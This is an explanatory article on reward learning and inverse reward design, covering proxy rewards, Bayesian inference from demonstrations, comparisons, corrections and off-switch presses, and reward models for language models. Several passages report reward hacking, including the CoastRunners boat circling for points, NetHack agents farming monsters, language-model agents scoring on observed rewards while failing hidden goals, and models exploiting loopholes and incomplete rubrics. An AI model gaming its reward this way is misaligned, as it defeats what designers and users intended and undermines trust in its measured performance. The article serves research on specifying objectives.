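# Inverse reward design and reward learning from human feedback as ways to specify an agent's objective

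## Background: giving an agent an objective, and how that goes wrong

Reward learning is a family of artificial intelligence methods that infer the objective an autonomous agent should pursue from evidence such as people's demonstrations, corrections and preferences between outcomes. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) extended the idea to the objective that a designer writes down, treating it as further evidence of what the designer meant. These methods exist because agents act on numerical objectives, and people are poor at writing them. Most of the theory comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a number called the reward.

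### Agents, rewards and regret

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates its arguments with a fictional robot that cleans an office. The state of the office at any moment includes the robot's position, where the messes are and whether the vase on the side table is intact. The robot takes an action, such as rolling forward or wiping the floor, and a new state follows, partly by chance. A trajectory is one complete run of states and actions, from when the robot leaves its charging dock to when it returns. A policy is the rule that determines which action the robot takes in each state, or the probability of each action.

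A reward function assigns numbers to states, actions or whole trajectories, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total. In the common linear form the designer picks some features, meaning measurable quantities such as messes removed, minutes spent and vases broken, and gives each one a weight. The reward of a trajectory ξ is then the weighted sum

r(ξ; w) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + …

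where each φ is the value of a feature and each w is its weight. Suppose the office's owner would put 10 on every mess removed, −1 on every minute and −40 on every broken vase. A robot that goes round the side table, removes three messes in 12 minutes and breaks nothing earns 30 − 12 = 18. If it cuts past the table it finishes in 8 minutes but knocks over the vase, and earns 30 − 8 − 40 = −18.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) defines regret as the difference between the best possible performance on a task and the agent's actual performance. If going round the table is the best the robot can do, the shortcut has a regret of 18 − (−18) = 36. The best policy is rarely known outside toy problems, so researchers usually have to estimate regret.

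All of this assumes that a sum of numbers can express a goal. Reinforcement-learning researchers call that assumption the reward hypothesis, and *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* describes it as a backdrop to the field. If the assumption fails for some goal, no reward can capture that goal, however carefully someone infers the reward.

### The true reward, the proxy and the reward design problem

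The owner's three weights are invented for this example, and real owners could not state theirs. The true reward is the reward function that would capture what a person wants, and nobody has written it down. The agent optimises a proxy reward, which somebody wrote or a program learned. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) defines the alignment problem as the gap between the two. This kind of gap existed before people worried about it. For example, a designer who cares how often a classifier makes mistakes will often train it on a different quantity that is easier to compute with.

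Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, define what makes a proxy reward optimal. They start with a fitness function, which scores the agent's whole history and serves as the true reward. They then specify a range of environments and a set of candidate reward functions. The optimal reward is the candidate that leads the agent to the highest expected fitness as it learns in those environments.

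The reward function that produces the most fitness need not resemble the fitness function. In one experiment, an agent lived in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Each time step without hunger added one unit of fitness. Drinking added none, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The experiment tested 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a value to every combination of hunger and thirst, and agents learned under them for lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Many of these functions beat the best reward based on fitness alone, and all that did so penalised thirst. The size of the penalty mattered a good deal, and fitness was highest at a penalty of 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1. When the reward made drinking too attractive, the agent stayed well hydrated but gained less fitness.

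A proxy can differ from the true reward without being a mistake, because a learner with limited experience may do better with hints built into its reward. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, therefore separate the agent's goals from the designer's and choose the agent's goals to serve the designer's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also study the problem of choosing a proxy, but they focus on the designer's limitations instead of the agent's, since the designer can get the proxy wrong. Their version consists of the true reward, a model of the world without rewards, a set of possible proxies, and a model of how the agent will behave when it optimises each proxy in that world. The designer has to choose a proxy that leads to behaviour scoring well on the true reward.

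The world in that definition is the training environment the designer has in mind. The definition doesn't cover how the proxy performs in other environments, so a designer can solve the problem perfectly and still produce a reward that fails elsewhere.

Reward design is less systematic in practice than in the formalism. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports on eight teams working on self-driving cars that explained how they had arrived at their rewards. All eight had written a linear reward and then adjusted the weights or features by hand until the learning algorithm produced acceptable driving. This procedure tests a proxy only in the situations the team happened to run. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) describes a more systematic procedure, which starts from objectives that people state and narrows the weights by asking about their preferences.

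### Side effects and reward hacking

A side effect happens when the proxy leaves out something that matters. Suppose the robot's designer never thought about the vase and wrote weights only for messes and minutes. The shortcut now scores 22 and the detour 18, so the robot takes the shortcut. Leaving a feature out amounts to giving it a weight of zero, so the robot will accept any amount of damage to save four minutes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues trace the pattern back to King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold without making an exception for his food and his family.

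A designer can add a penalty for broken vases, then one for electrical sockets, then one for scratched walls. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a suite of small test environments for learning agents, criticizes such lists as laborious and brittle. Amodei and colleagues give a reason why the effects a list omits are likely to be harmful. An office's current arrangement already reflects what people want from it, so a careless change is more likely to make it worse than better.

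In reward hacking, the agent raises the proxy without producing the intended result. Suppose the designer restores the −40 for vases but can measure messes only through the robot's camera, so a mess counts as removed when it is out of view. A robot that spends one minute turning its camera to the wall scores 30 − 1 = 29 but leaves the floor as dirty as before.

| What the robot does | True reward | Proxy without the vase | Proxy read from the camera |
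|---|---|---|---|
| Goes round the table and cleans | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Takes the shortcut and breaks the vase | −18 | 22 | −18 |
| Turns the camera to the wall | −1 | −1 | 29 |

Amodei and colleagues give a variant in which the designer notices that good cleaning correlates with heavy bleach use and rewards the robot for using bleach. The robot can then earn reward by pouring bleach down the drain. The correlation held only until the robot optimised for it, a pattern economists call Goodhart's law. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites a stricter formal definition, under which reward hacking occurs when optimising an imperfect proxy lowers the expected true reward. The broken vase can meet that definition too, and writers in the field do not always distinguish the two failures.

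In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described the standard historical example, an agent they had trained on the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Human players understand that the aim is to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points only for hitting targets along the route. The team assumed that the score would reflect success in the race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players. Clark and Amodei proposed several remedies, including learning from human demonstrations, since nearly all demonstrators would try to finish the race, and using a small amount of human feedback on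 the agent's runs.

Dharna and colleagues argue that the circling depended on the course as well as the scoring rule, because the same rule would probably not have produced it if the targets had stood elsewhere or the course had lacked a lagoon. Whether a reward is a good proxy depends partly on the environment, which is why the reward design problem includes a model of the world. Dharna and colleagues also describe a competition on the dungeon game NetHack in which researchers trained agents on game score, because agents complete the game too rarely to learn from doing so. Many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters over and over.

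Current language models show the same gap between observed reward and intended result. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, rewrote the gridworld suite as text and compared the reward that the agent can observe with a hidden score for what the designers wanted. In a grid with a shortcut through a hazardous area, GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 on the observed reward and 13.39 on the hidden one. Further training of smaller models directly on the observed reward widened the gap. Their miniature boat race is weaker evidence, because the agent that looped also earned little observed reward. GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth between two cells and collected only 9.43, while a version of Qwen3 that completed laps collected 24.07.

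Outside gridworlds, the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports a tool-use benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes at a rate of 0.6%, compared with 13.9% for R1-Zero, a variant with added reinforcement learning. The comparison covers one model family under one protocol, but the increase is what one would expect if stronger optimisation finds more loopholes in a proxy objective.

### Stating an objective and adopting it

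In all these cases the objective itself is wrong, a problem the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls goal misspecification. A trained system can also go wrong when the objective is right, which the report calls goal misgeneralisation.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated the second problem with CoinRun, a platform game that awards 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent dodged obstacles as well as before but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The reward was correct throughout, but "reach the coin" and "go right" had earned the same points in every training level, and the agent had learned the easier one. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of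 the training levels greatly reduced the failure. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to collect it anywhere.

An agent's goals can also depend on rewards that no longer apply. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, 96 of them on one goal and then another. They then offered the agents pairs of objects. The agents trained on two goals still favoured features of the first, even where the second lacked those features. The mazes are deliberately simple, but large commercial models also go through several stages of training with different objectives.

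Amodei and colleagues distinguish the two problems by noting that a wrong objective leads to harmful results even with perfect learning and infinite data. An agent that perfectly maximised the CoastRunners score would still have no reason to finish the race in the normal way, whereas one that perfectly maximised the CoinRun reward would fetch the coin. Inverse reward design and reward learning address the problem of the wrong objective. Even if they succeeded completely and delivered the true reward, a system trained on it might not pursue it.

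### Bayes' rule

Treating what people do as evidence of the true reward requires a way to weigh evidence. Most of the methods use Bayes' rule, which multiplies the probability of each hypothesis before the evidence (the prior) by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis holds (the likelihood), and then rescales the results so that they sum to one. The rescaled numbers are the posterior:

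P(R | D) = P(D | R) P(R) / Σ P(D | R′) P(R′)

where R is a candidate reward, D is the evidence and the sum runs over all the candidates R′.

Suppose the cleaning robot starts with two candidates, "the vase matters" and "the vase does not matter", each with probability 0.5. It then sees the owner walk the long way round the side table. An owner who cares about the vase would do this with probability 0.9, and an owner who does not care would do it with probability 0.3. Multiplying each candidate's starting probability by the probability of the detour gives 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Dividing each by their sum, 0.60, gives a posterior of 0.75 that the vase matters and 0.25 that it does not. A second detour, if it is independent of the first, raises 0.75 to 0.90 by the same arithmetic.

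Evidence that is equally probable under both candidates doesn't change the posterior. For example, the robot learns nothing about vases from watching the owner cross an empty corridor, however often it watches. The figures 0.9 and 0.3 come from a human model, which is an assumption about how a person's wants affect their behaviour. If this owner always walks round the table out of habit, the correct likelihoods are equal and the posterior should have stayed at 0.5, but a robot with the wrong model would still reach 0.90 after two detours.

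## Demonstrations, comparisons and corrections as evidence of an objective

The cleaning robot's conclusion about the vase rested on two detours and two invented likelihoods. Reward learning turns that calculation into a general method. The argument that such a method can give an agent a workable objective has five steps:

1. The person has an objective that a reward function can express.
2. The person's behaviour depends on that objective in a way that a human model can describe.
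3. The candidate rewards include the true reward, or one close to it.
4. The evidence separates the true reward from candidates that would make the agent act differently.
5. An agent that optimises the inferred reward scores well on the true reward.

Each step can fail even if the others hold. If an owner's wishes conflict or change from day to day, the robot has no single reward to find. Nathan Lambert's *Lecture 8*, on the data used to train language models from human feedback, lists the classical conditions under which one number can represent a person's preferences. For example, the person must be able to rank any two options and must never prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Lambert thinks the people who label data for language models meet essentially none of these conditions.

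Even when a person's objective is stable, habit can make them act in ways that do not reflect it. If no candidate reward has a feature for vases, the robot will attribute every detour around them to something else, such as a preference for long walks. If the owner only ever crosses the empty corridor, the robot cannot use that evidence to distinguish between the candidates. The inferred reward also has to stay accurate in situations that the agent brings about but the person never did.

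Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that an agent can perform nearly as well as an expert, as measured by the expert's unknown reward, without recovering that reward. This is possible when the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as messes removed, minutes spent and vases broken, because an agent that matches the expert's average on each feature earns the same expected reward whatever the weights are.

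### Why infer a reward instead of copying behaviour

An agent that only has to match an expert could copy the expert's actions directly, which is easier for many tasks. Copying works less well when the surroundings change. If the robot has memorised the owner's path through the office and someone moves the side table, that path may now run into the table, while a robot that has learned the weights on messes, minutes and vases can plan a new one.

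An agent that infers a reward can also outperform the person who supplied the evidence. If an owner takes 20 minutes to do a job the robot could do in 12, the demonstration still reveals that time matters and vases matter more, and the robot can use those weights to find the faster run. People cannot demonstrate some behaviour at all. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot with many joints and a body quite unlike a human one, whose movements people can judge but not perform.

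Learning a reward relies more heavily on the human model than copying a policy does. A copied policy reproduces the owner's mistakes, but a learned reward can encode them as goals and lead the agent to pursue them more effectively than the owner ever did.

### Reward-rational choice

Researchers developed separate reward learning methods for demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and other signals. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that many of these methods share a structure. In each, the person picks one option from a set and tends to pick options that lead to high reward.

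For a robot to interpret a signal this way, its designer has to supply a choice set and a grounding. The choice set, C, contains the options the person could have picked. The grounding, ψ, translates each option into robot behaviour. The robot needs a grounding because a reward function scores trajectories and can't be applied directly to a sentence or a push.

The probability that a person with reward r picks option c* is then

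P(c* | r, C) = exp(β · r(ψ(c*))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c)))

where the sum runs over every option c in C. This human model is Boltzmann rationality, and β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the person picks at random. As β grows, the person almost always picks the best option, and the formula turns into a hard constraint that eliminates every reward under which another option would have scored higher. Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential form as the least committal description of a person whose choices fall short of the best by some fixed amount on average, though whether people really choose this way is an empirical question.

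Bayes' rule then updates the robot's beliefs:

P(r | c*) ∝ P(c* | r, C) · P(r)

Suppose the owner shows the robot how to clean and takes the detour round the side table instead of the shortcut, the only other route. If the vase matters, the detour is worth 18 and the shortcut −18. If it doesn't, the detour is still worth 18 but the shortcut is worth 22. With β = 0.1, the formula gives the detour a probability of 0.97 for an owner who cares about the vase and 0.40 for one who doesn't. A robot that started at even odds becomes 71% sure that the vase matters. With β = 1, the same demonstration makes it 98% sure, and with β = 0 it stays at 50%.

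The choice set matters just as much. If a chair was blocking the shortcut, the owner had only one route, which has a probability of 1 under both candidates, so the robot should learn nothing from the choice. A robot that overlooked the chair would still update to 71%. Jeon and colleagues point out this risk for every signal where the robot has to assume what the person's options were. The advantage of such signals is that they reflect the person's own search through far more options than anyone could list and show.

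Computing the exact posterior usually takes too much computation with realistic numbers of candidate rewards and options, so most methods approximate it or keep only the reward that best explains the evidence. That reward may be represented by the weights of a neural network.

### Demonstrations

Inferring a reward from demonstrations is called inverse reinforcement learning. Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng gave three algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal and characterised all the rewards that would make it so. These always include some useless ones. A reward of zero everywhere, for instance, makes every policy optimal, so no demonstration can exclude it under their assumption.

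In reward-rational choice, the options are all the trajectories the person could have demonstrated, and each trajectory stands for itself. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a small grid in which a robot has to reach a goal past a rug. A demonstration that goes round the rug to the goal counts against rewards that favour walking on the rug, because the person could have walked on it. It also counts against rewards that penalise the goal or favour a dirty rug, because other available paths missed the goal or grazed the rug.

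Ramachandran and Amir (2007) preserved the remaining ambiguity with a Bayesian version of inverse reinforcement learning, which returns a probability distribution over rewards. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) instead used the principle of maximum entropy. Among all distributions over paths whose average feature values match the demonstrations, they chose the one that adds the fewest further assumptions. In that distribution, a path's probability is proportional to the exponential of its reward, so this is the Boltzmann model again with β absorbed into the weights. The learning rule adjusts the weights until the predicted feature totals match those in the demonstrations. For example, if the demonstrators drive more motorway miles than the current weights predict, the weight on motorway miles goes up.

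Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose cars recorded more than 100,000 miles of travel over 12 weeks. They modelled the road network as over 300,000 segments and described each route by 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. They learned one set of weights for all the drivers from a fifth of the usable trips and used them to predict the routes of 7,403 other trips from their start and end points.

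| Method | Share of distance predicted correctly | Trips at least 90% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by expected travel time | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning, an earlier learning method | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Boltzmann choice at each junction | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy over whole routes | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The learned reward predicted routes better than every alternative, but nearly half the trips still departed from the predicted route by more than a tenth of their length. Because the test measures prediction, it supports predicting behaviour from an objective more than inferring an objective from behaviour. Another set of weights might predict the same routes but lead to different advice on a new road.

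The two Boltzmann methods in the table can lead a robot to infer different preferences from the same demonstrations. If there are three equally good routes from A to B, and two of them share their first road, a model of whole routes gives each a probability of one third. A model of choices at each junction splits the probability equally at the first fork, so the separate route gets one half and the other two get a quarter each. A robot using the junction model would infer that drivers who used all three routes equally often disliked the separate one. Ziebart and colleagues also made the calculation much faster by narrowing the choice set to a fixed class of reasonably good routes.

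### Comparisons and the Bradley-Terry loss

In a comparison, the person sees two trajectories and picks the better one. The robot knows the choice set exactly, and each option is again itself a trajectory. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, one noise-free answer divides the space of possible weights in two and rules out one side. The robot learns nothing about what the two trajectories have in common. If both reach the goal, for example, the answer doesn't show how much the goal is worth.

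The usual training method follows from the Boltzmann formula with two options. Write r₁ and r₂ for the rewards of the two trajectories, and let their scale absorb β. Then

P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

where the second form comes from dividing top and bottom by exp(r₁), and σ, the logistic function, is simply a name for the result. This is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Chess ratings work in a similar way, with the difference between two players' ratings giving the probability that one beats the other.

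To fit a reward to many judgements, the algorithm looks for the one that makes them most probable. If the judgements are independent, their joint probability is a product. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign gives a quantity to minimise, the Bradley-Terry loss:

L = −Σ log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

For a weighted sum of features, each step of gradient descent on one judgement changes the weights by

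η · (1 − p) · (φ(preferred) − φ(rejected))

where η is the step size and p is the probability the model had given to the person's actual choice. A judgement that the model already expected changes little.

The designer who left out the vase chose weights that, divided by ten for convenience, are 1 per mess, −0.1 per minute and 0 per vase. The detour (three messes, 12 minutes, no vases) scores 1.8, and the shortcut (three messes, 8 minutes, one vase) scores 2.2. The owner prefers the detour. The model had assigned that answer a probability of σ(−0.4) = 0.40, for a loss of 0.91. The detour minus the shortcut is 0 messes, +4 minutes and −1 vase. With η = 0.1, the update adds 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.06 times these differences to the weights, which become 1, +0.14 and −0.06. The model now assigns the owner's answer a probability of 0.65, and the loss falls to 0.43.

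The new weights predict the answer better, but partly for the wrong reason, because they now reward extra minutes. One comparison could not show whether the owner chose the run for its intact vase or its extra length. If the owner also prefers a 12-minute run to an otherwise identical 15-minute run, the same rule moves the weight on minutes back to −0.04 and leaves the weight on the vase at −0.06. Further passes over both judgements then raise the penalty for breaking the vase until the model predicts both answers. Whether the evidence separates the candidates therefore depends on which pairs the person compares.

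### From Atari games to language models

Christiano and colleagues showed in 2017 that comparisons could train large neural networks. In their system, an agent practised a task to maximise a predicted reward while people compared pairs of one- to two-second video clips of its behaviour and a neural network learned to predict reward from their answers. A network trained on human judgements to output a reward is called a reward model. The researchers added one assumption to the Bradley-Terry formula, a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people make mistakes even when one clip is far better.

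| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 per task | Nearly matched training on the true reward, though less stably |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Substantial learning on most games, but no progress past the first level of Q*bert |
| Backflips by a simulated hopping robot | 900 | Repeated backflips with upright landings |
| Moving on one leg by Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner | 800 | Learned from under an hour of feedback |
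| Keeping level with other cars in the game Enduro | About 1,300 | Stayed level for much of each run, with errors when the background changed |

In the robotics and Atari tasks, the researchers could check the agent against a true reward that it never received. Contractors judged most of the clips for these tasks, working from a description of one or two sentences, so the experiment tested whether comparisons can convey an objective that someone has already chosen. The researchers judged the clips for the last three behaviours, which had no written reward.

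In some cases the learned reward worked better than the true one. On Enduro, the contractors tended to reward any progress towards overtaking, which gave the agent something to learn from long before it could pass a car by chance. This fits the earlier finding that the best reward for a limited learner need not resemble the designer's measure of success.

When the researchers used only comparisons collected at the start of training, the reward model captured just part of the true reward, because the early clips contained too little of the behaviour that the agent later showed. On Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, and played endless rallies.

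For language models, the two options are usually two responses to the same prompt. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the reward model as a proxy objective that replaces the environment's reward. In the standard design, developers add a single-number output to a language model and train it with the same Bradley-Terry loss. They normally train for only one pass through the data because more passes lead to overfitting, according to *Notes on RLHF*, a reader's summary of Lambert's book.

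The source of the judgements has changed more than the loss. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training language models, collects no new human judgements for this stage. It uses an existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, to score the new model's responses to prompts from a public dataset. The objective is therefore whatever the reward model learned about people's preferences, even though those people never saw the new model's responses. Christiano and colleagues' Pong result is a reason for caution here, although a broadly trained reward model was trained on far more varied behaviour than a few early clips.

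*CDRRM* (2026) describes a shift from reward models that output only a score to generative reward models, which write a critique or a chain of reasoning before they judge. *RRC* (2026) trained both kinds on HelpSteer3, a dataset of 40,500 labelled preference examples, and used the written comments that came with the labels as examples of reasoning for the generative kind. Reinforcement learning still requires a numerical reward, and one common way to get it from a generative model is to take the probability the model assigns to the word expressing its preference. *RRC* uses this method as its main baseline.

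Other developers have the model judge responses against a rubric, a list of explicit criteria. People once wrote the rubrics by hand, and *OpenRubrics* (2025) generates them automatically to make the method easier to scale. Rubrics make it easier to see why a response received its score, but like any written objective, they can leave something out. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites evidence that models exploit incomplete rubrics, so a higher rubric score does not always mean a better response.

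### Physical corrections

When someone working next to a robot arm pushes it, a conventional controller treats the push as a disturbance and returns the arm to its planned path as soon as the person lets go. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, 2017) instead treats the push as evidence that the robot has the wrong objective. If someone pushes down an arm that is carrying a mug high above a table, the robot should infer that height matters and keep the mug low for the rest of the task.

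The options are all the pushes the person could have given. A push lasts only a moment, so the grounding has to extend it into a complete trajectory. The method bends the robot's planned path ξ_R smoothly around the point of contact and treats the resulting path, ξ_H, as the one the person wanted. The robot then changes its weights by

α · (φ(ξ_H) − φ(ξ_R))

where α is a step size. This is the Bradley-Terry update without the factor (1 − p), so an expected correction moves the weights as far as a surprising one with the same difference in features. A push counts against rewards under which the original path was at least as good as the corrected one. It usually carries no information about the destination, since the original and corrected paths end in the same place.

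Ten participants tried the method on a robot arm that had the wrong objective for carrying a cup. Depending on the task, the arm tilted the cup, lifted it too high above the table or passed it over a laptop. The learning robot required significantly less force and contact time from participants than a conventional controller that returned to its original path, and it came significantly closer to the desired behaviour. Participants rated its understanding of the task at 5.1 on a seven-point scale, against 1.7 for the conventional controller, but they did not find it more predictable.

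The study made the inference fairly easy. The researchers chose the objective and showed participants the desired path, and the robot had to consider only two features, the speed of the movement and the one that was wrong. Outside the laboratory, a push meant to lower a mug may also bring it closer to the person's body, and the update would change the weights on both height and distance from the body. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues later extended the approach to such noisy corrections in *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021), aiming to reduce unintended learning.

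A person can also give the robot an improved version of its whole trajectory, which the robot can treat as an ordinary comparison between the old path and the new one. This assumes less about the person than treating a push as the best one available, because the new path only has to be better than the old one.

### The off switch

Pressing the off switch looks like a poor source of information, since it conveys only one bit. Earlier work analysed it as a game with a single move. Jeon and colleagues extended the analysis to a robot in the middle of a trajectory by treating the person's action as a choice between pressing the switch and doing nothing. Pressing it stands for a trajectory in which the robot stops and stays where it is after what it has done so far, while doing nothing stands for the rest of the robot's plan.

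Pressing the off switch is therefore evidence against every reward under which it would have been better to let the robot finish. Suppose the owner switches off the cleaning robot just before it reaches the side table, with two messes still to clean. An owner who didn't care about the vase would have given up two clean patches and gained nothing, so the press is strong evidence that the plan contained something bad, but it doesn't show what. The robot might have been about to break the vase, or to run over a cable that its features don't represent.

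Praise and punishment need a similar reinterpretation, because studies of human trainers have found that people judge performance against their expectations rather than giving +1 and −1 as literal amounts of reward. Jeon and colleagues therefore ground praise in the trajectory the robot took and punishment in the one the person had expected. Under this reading, a trainer who stops praising a competent robot may only have raised their expectations.

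### Instructions

When a person gives a spoken instruction, the options are all the instructions they might have given. Each instruction corresponds to the trajectories consistent with it, usually weighted equally, and the person tends to choose an instruction whose trajectories are good on average.

This helps with the problem that a robot can follow some instructions by doing nothing. A robot told to "keep away from the side table", for example, can comply by never leaving its charging dock. Suppose it can take the detour, take the shortcut or stay at the dock, and its owner is one of two people. One wants a clean office and an intact vase, and values the three trajectories at 1, −1 and 0. The other wants the robot to stay put, and values them at 0, 0 and 1. The detour and staying put both comply with the instruction, and their average value is 0.5 for either owner, so the robot can't tell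 from the instruction alone which owner it has.

The other instructions the owner could have given help the robot tell which owner it has. One is "stay at the dock", which averages 0 for the first owner and 1 for the second. Another is "clean the office", which permits both the detour and the shortcut and averages 0 for both owners. With β = 2, the first owner says "keep away from the side table" with probability 0.58 and the second with probability 0.24. If the robot starts from even odds, hearing this makes it about 70% sure that it should get on with the cleaning. People reason in the same way when they assume that a speaker who wanted something else would have said so, and Jeon and colleagues show that their treatment of language is equivalent to a standard model of such reasoning in linguistics. The hard part in practice is grounding, because the robot has to know which trajectories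 fit the words.

### The state in which people left the world

A robot can gather evidence of what people want even when nobody is trying to teach it. If people have lived in a room for years and a vase in the middle of the floor is still intact, this suggests that they have been walking round it. Amodei and colleagues had used the same observation to argue that careless changes tend to do harm. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turned it into a method for learning rewards.

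Their algorithm infers a reward from the state in which the robot finds the room. For each candidate reward, it adds up the probabilities of all the past trajectories that end in that state, using the Boltzmann model for the person's actions, and then selects the reward that makes the observed state most probable. This counts against rewards under which the person would probably have left the room looking different. An intact vase is good evidence of this sort, but the robot learns very little from a carpet that looks the same whether or not people walk on it.

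Shah and colleagues built several small grid environments in which the written reward left something out, then added the inferred reward to it. They compared the result with two simpler safeguards, a penalty for any departure from the initial state and a penalty for actions that put other states out of reach. All three methods kept the robot from breaking a vase on its way to a door. The methods differed when the right behaviour required a change. In one environment, two apples lay in a basket and the written reward was zero. Only the inferred reward led the robot to pick more apples. In another, a toy train needed a new battery, and both safeguards discouraged the robot from using one unless the written reward explicitly included a working train. Because one battery was already missing and the train was running, the robot inferred that a running train was worth a battery.

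The robot also inferred that the person disliked batteries, because this explained the missing battery nearly as well. The mistake did no harm there, but it might in a house where someone was saving batteries for a torch. The method failed when the vase stood far from the person's known route. A person who never came near the vase would have left it intact whether or not they valued it, so the robot gave the vase a weight close to zero and walked over it.

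In these experiments, the robot started with the rules of its world and a hand-written list of features. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, relaxed both assumptions by training networks to represent states and infer the actions that led to them. Given a single state from an expert's run, their algorithm reproduced particular skills in simulated robots. Learning skills that are visible in a single snapshot of the robot is a much narrower goal than learning a household's preferences.

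### Combining signals

A robot can combine different signals, such as a demonstration, a push and a comparison, by multiplying their likelihoods if the signals are independent given the reward. Each likelihood has its own choice set, grounding and β.

Jeon and colleagues combined a designed reward, an improved trajectory and a comparison to infer the objective of a simulated robot arm. The arm had to balance efficiency against its distance from a person and from a table, and they began with 1,371 candidate settings of the weights on these three factors. They treated the reward written by the designer as evidence, like the other feedback. It worked in two training environments but left many candidates that behaved badly in two others. The improved trajectory then ruled out candidates that sacrificed too much efficiency to stay near the table. After one further comparison, every remaining candidate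 produced the right path in all four environments.

A robot that can ask for different kinds of evidence should ask for whichever it expects to learn the most from, after allowing for the person's time. Jeon and colleagues tested this with demonstrations and comparisons in eight grids where the reward depended on three colour features. They asked questions in four grids, measured regret in the other four, and averaged the results over 50 true rewards. Demonstrations were better at first, because a single one rules out rewards that favour any of the many alternatives. Their value soon levelled off, and comparisons then made finer distinctions. Using both gave lower regret than demonstrations alone, and reached it in fewer rounds than comparisons alone. The simulated person never made a mistake, so the experiment doesn't show when demonstrations from real people, who do make mistakes, stop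 being useful.

Other researchers had already chosen this order by hand. Ibarz and colleagues (2018), as described in the survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), trained an agent on human demonstrations before asking for comparisons. They also added the demonstrations to the comparison data, assuming that a human trajectory is always better than the agent's. That assumption is useful early on but false once the agent outperforms the demonstrators.

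Combining signals is also difficult in practice. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) observes that existing methods either needed prior information about the person's intended task or had to run reinforcement learning to find the best trajectory. Both requirements are awkward for a robot meant to learn while someone is holding its arm.

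Multiplying the likelihoods also misses some evidence when the person can choose which signal to give. Someone who switches a robot off when they could have pushed it onto a better path implies that no available push would have been good enough. Jeon and colleagues call the choice of signal a meta-choice, and model it as a Boltzmann choice between types of signal with its own rationality parameter, β₀.

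The test of this idea used a grid with a goal and an area of lava. When every possible correction led through the lava, the simulated person tended to switch the robot off, and a robot that considered the rejected corrections became more certain that lava was bad. When a safe correction existed, the person tended to use it, and the robot could infer from the unused off switch that reaching the goal was important. In both cases, the robot that considered the unused options ended with lower regret than one that considered each signal alone, and the advantage grew with β₀.

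The extra inference makes the robot learn worse if people choose between types of signal carelessly. When the simulated person picked the type at random but the robot assumed a deliberate choice, the robot's beliefs moved far from what the evidence supported and its regret rose. The same would happen with someone who always uses the off switch because it is the nearest button. Jeon and colleagues suggest dropping the assumption of deliberate choice for such people.

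## Inverse reward design: the written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose treating the reward function a designer writes as evidence of what she wants, like a demonstration or a push, rather than as the definition of the agent's task, which is how people usually treat it. The designer wrote numbers that made the agent behave well in the setting she had in mind, so the agent should interpret them in light of that setting when it infers the true reward.

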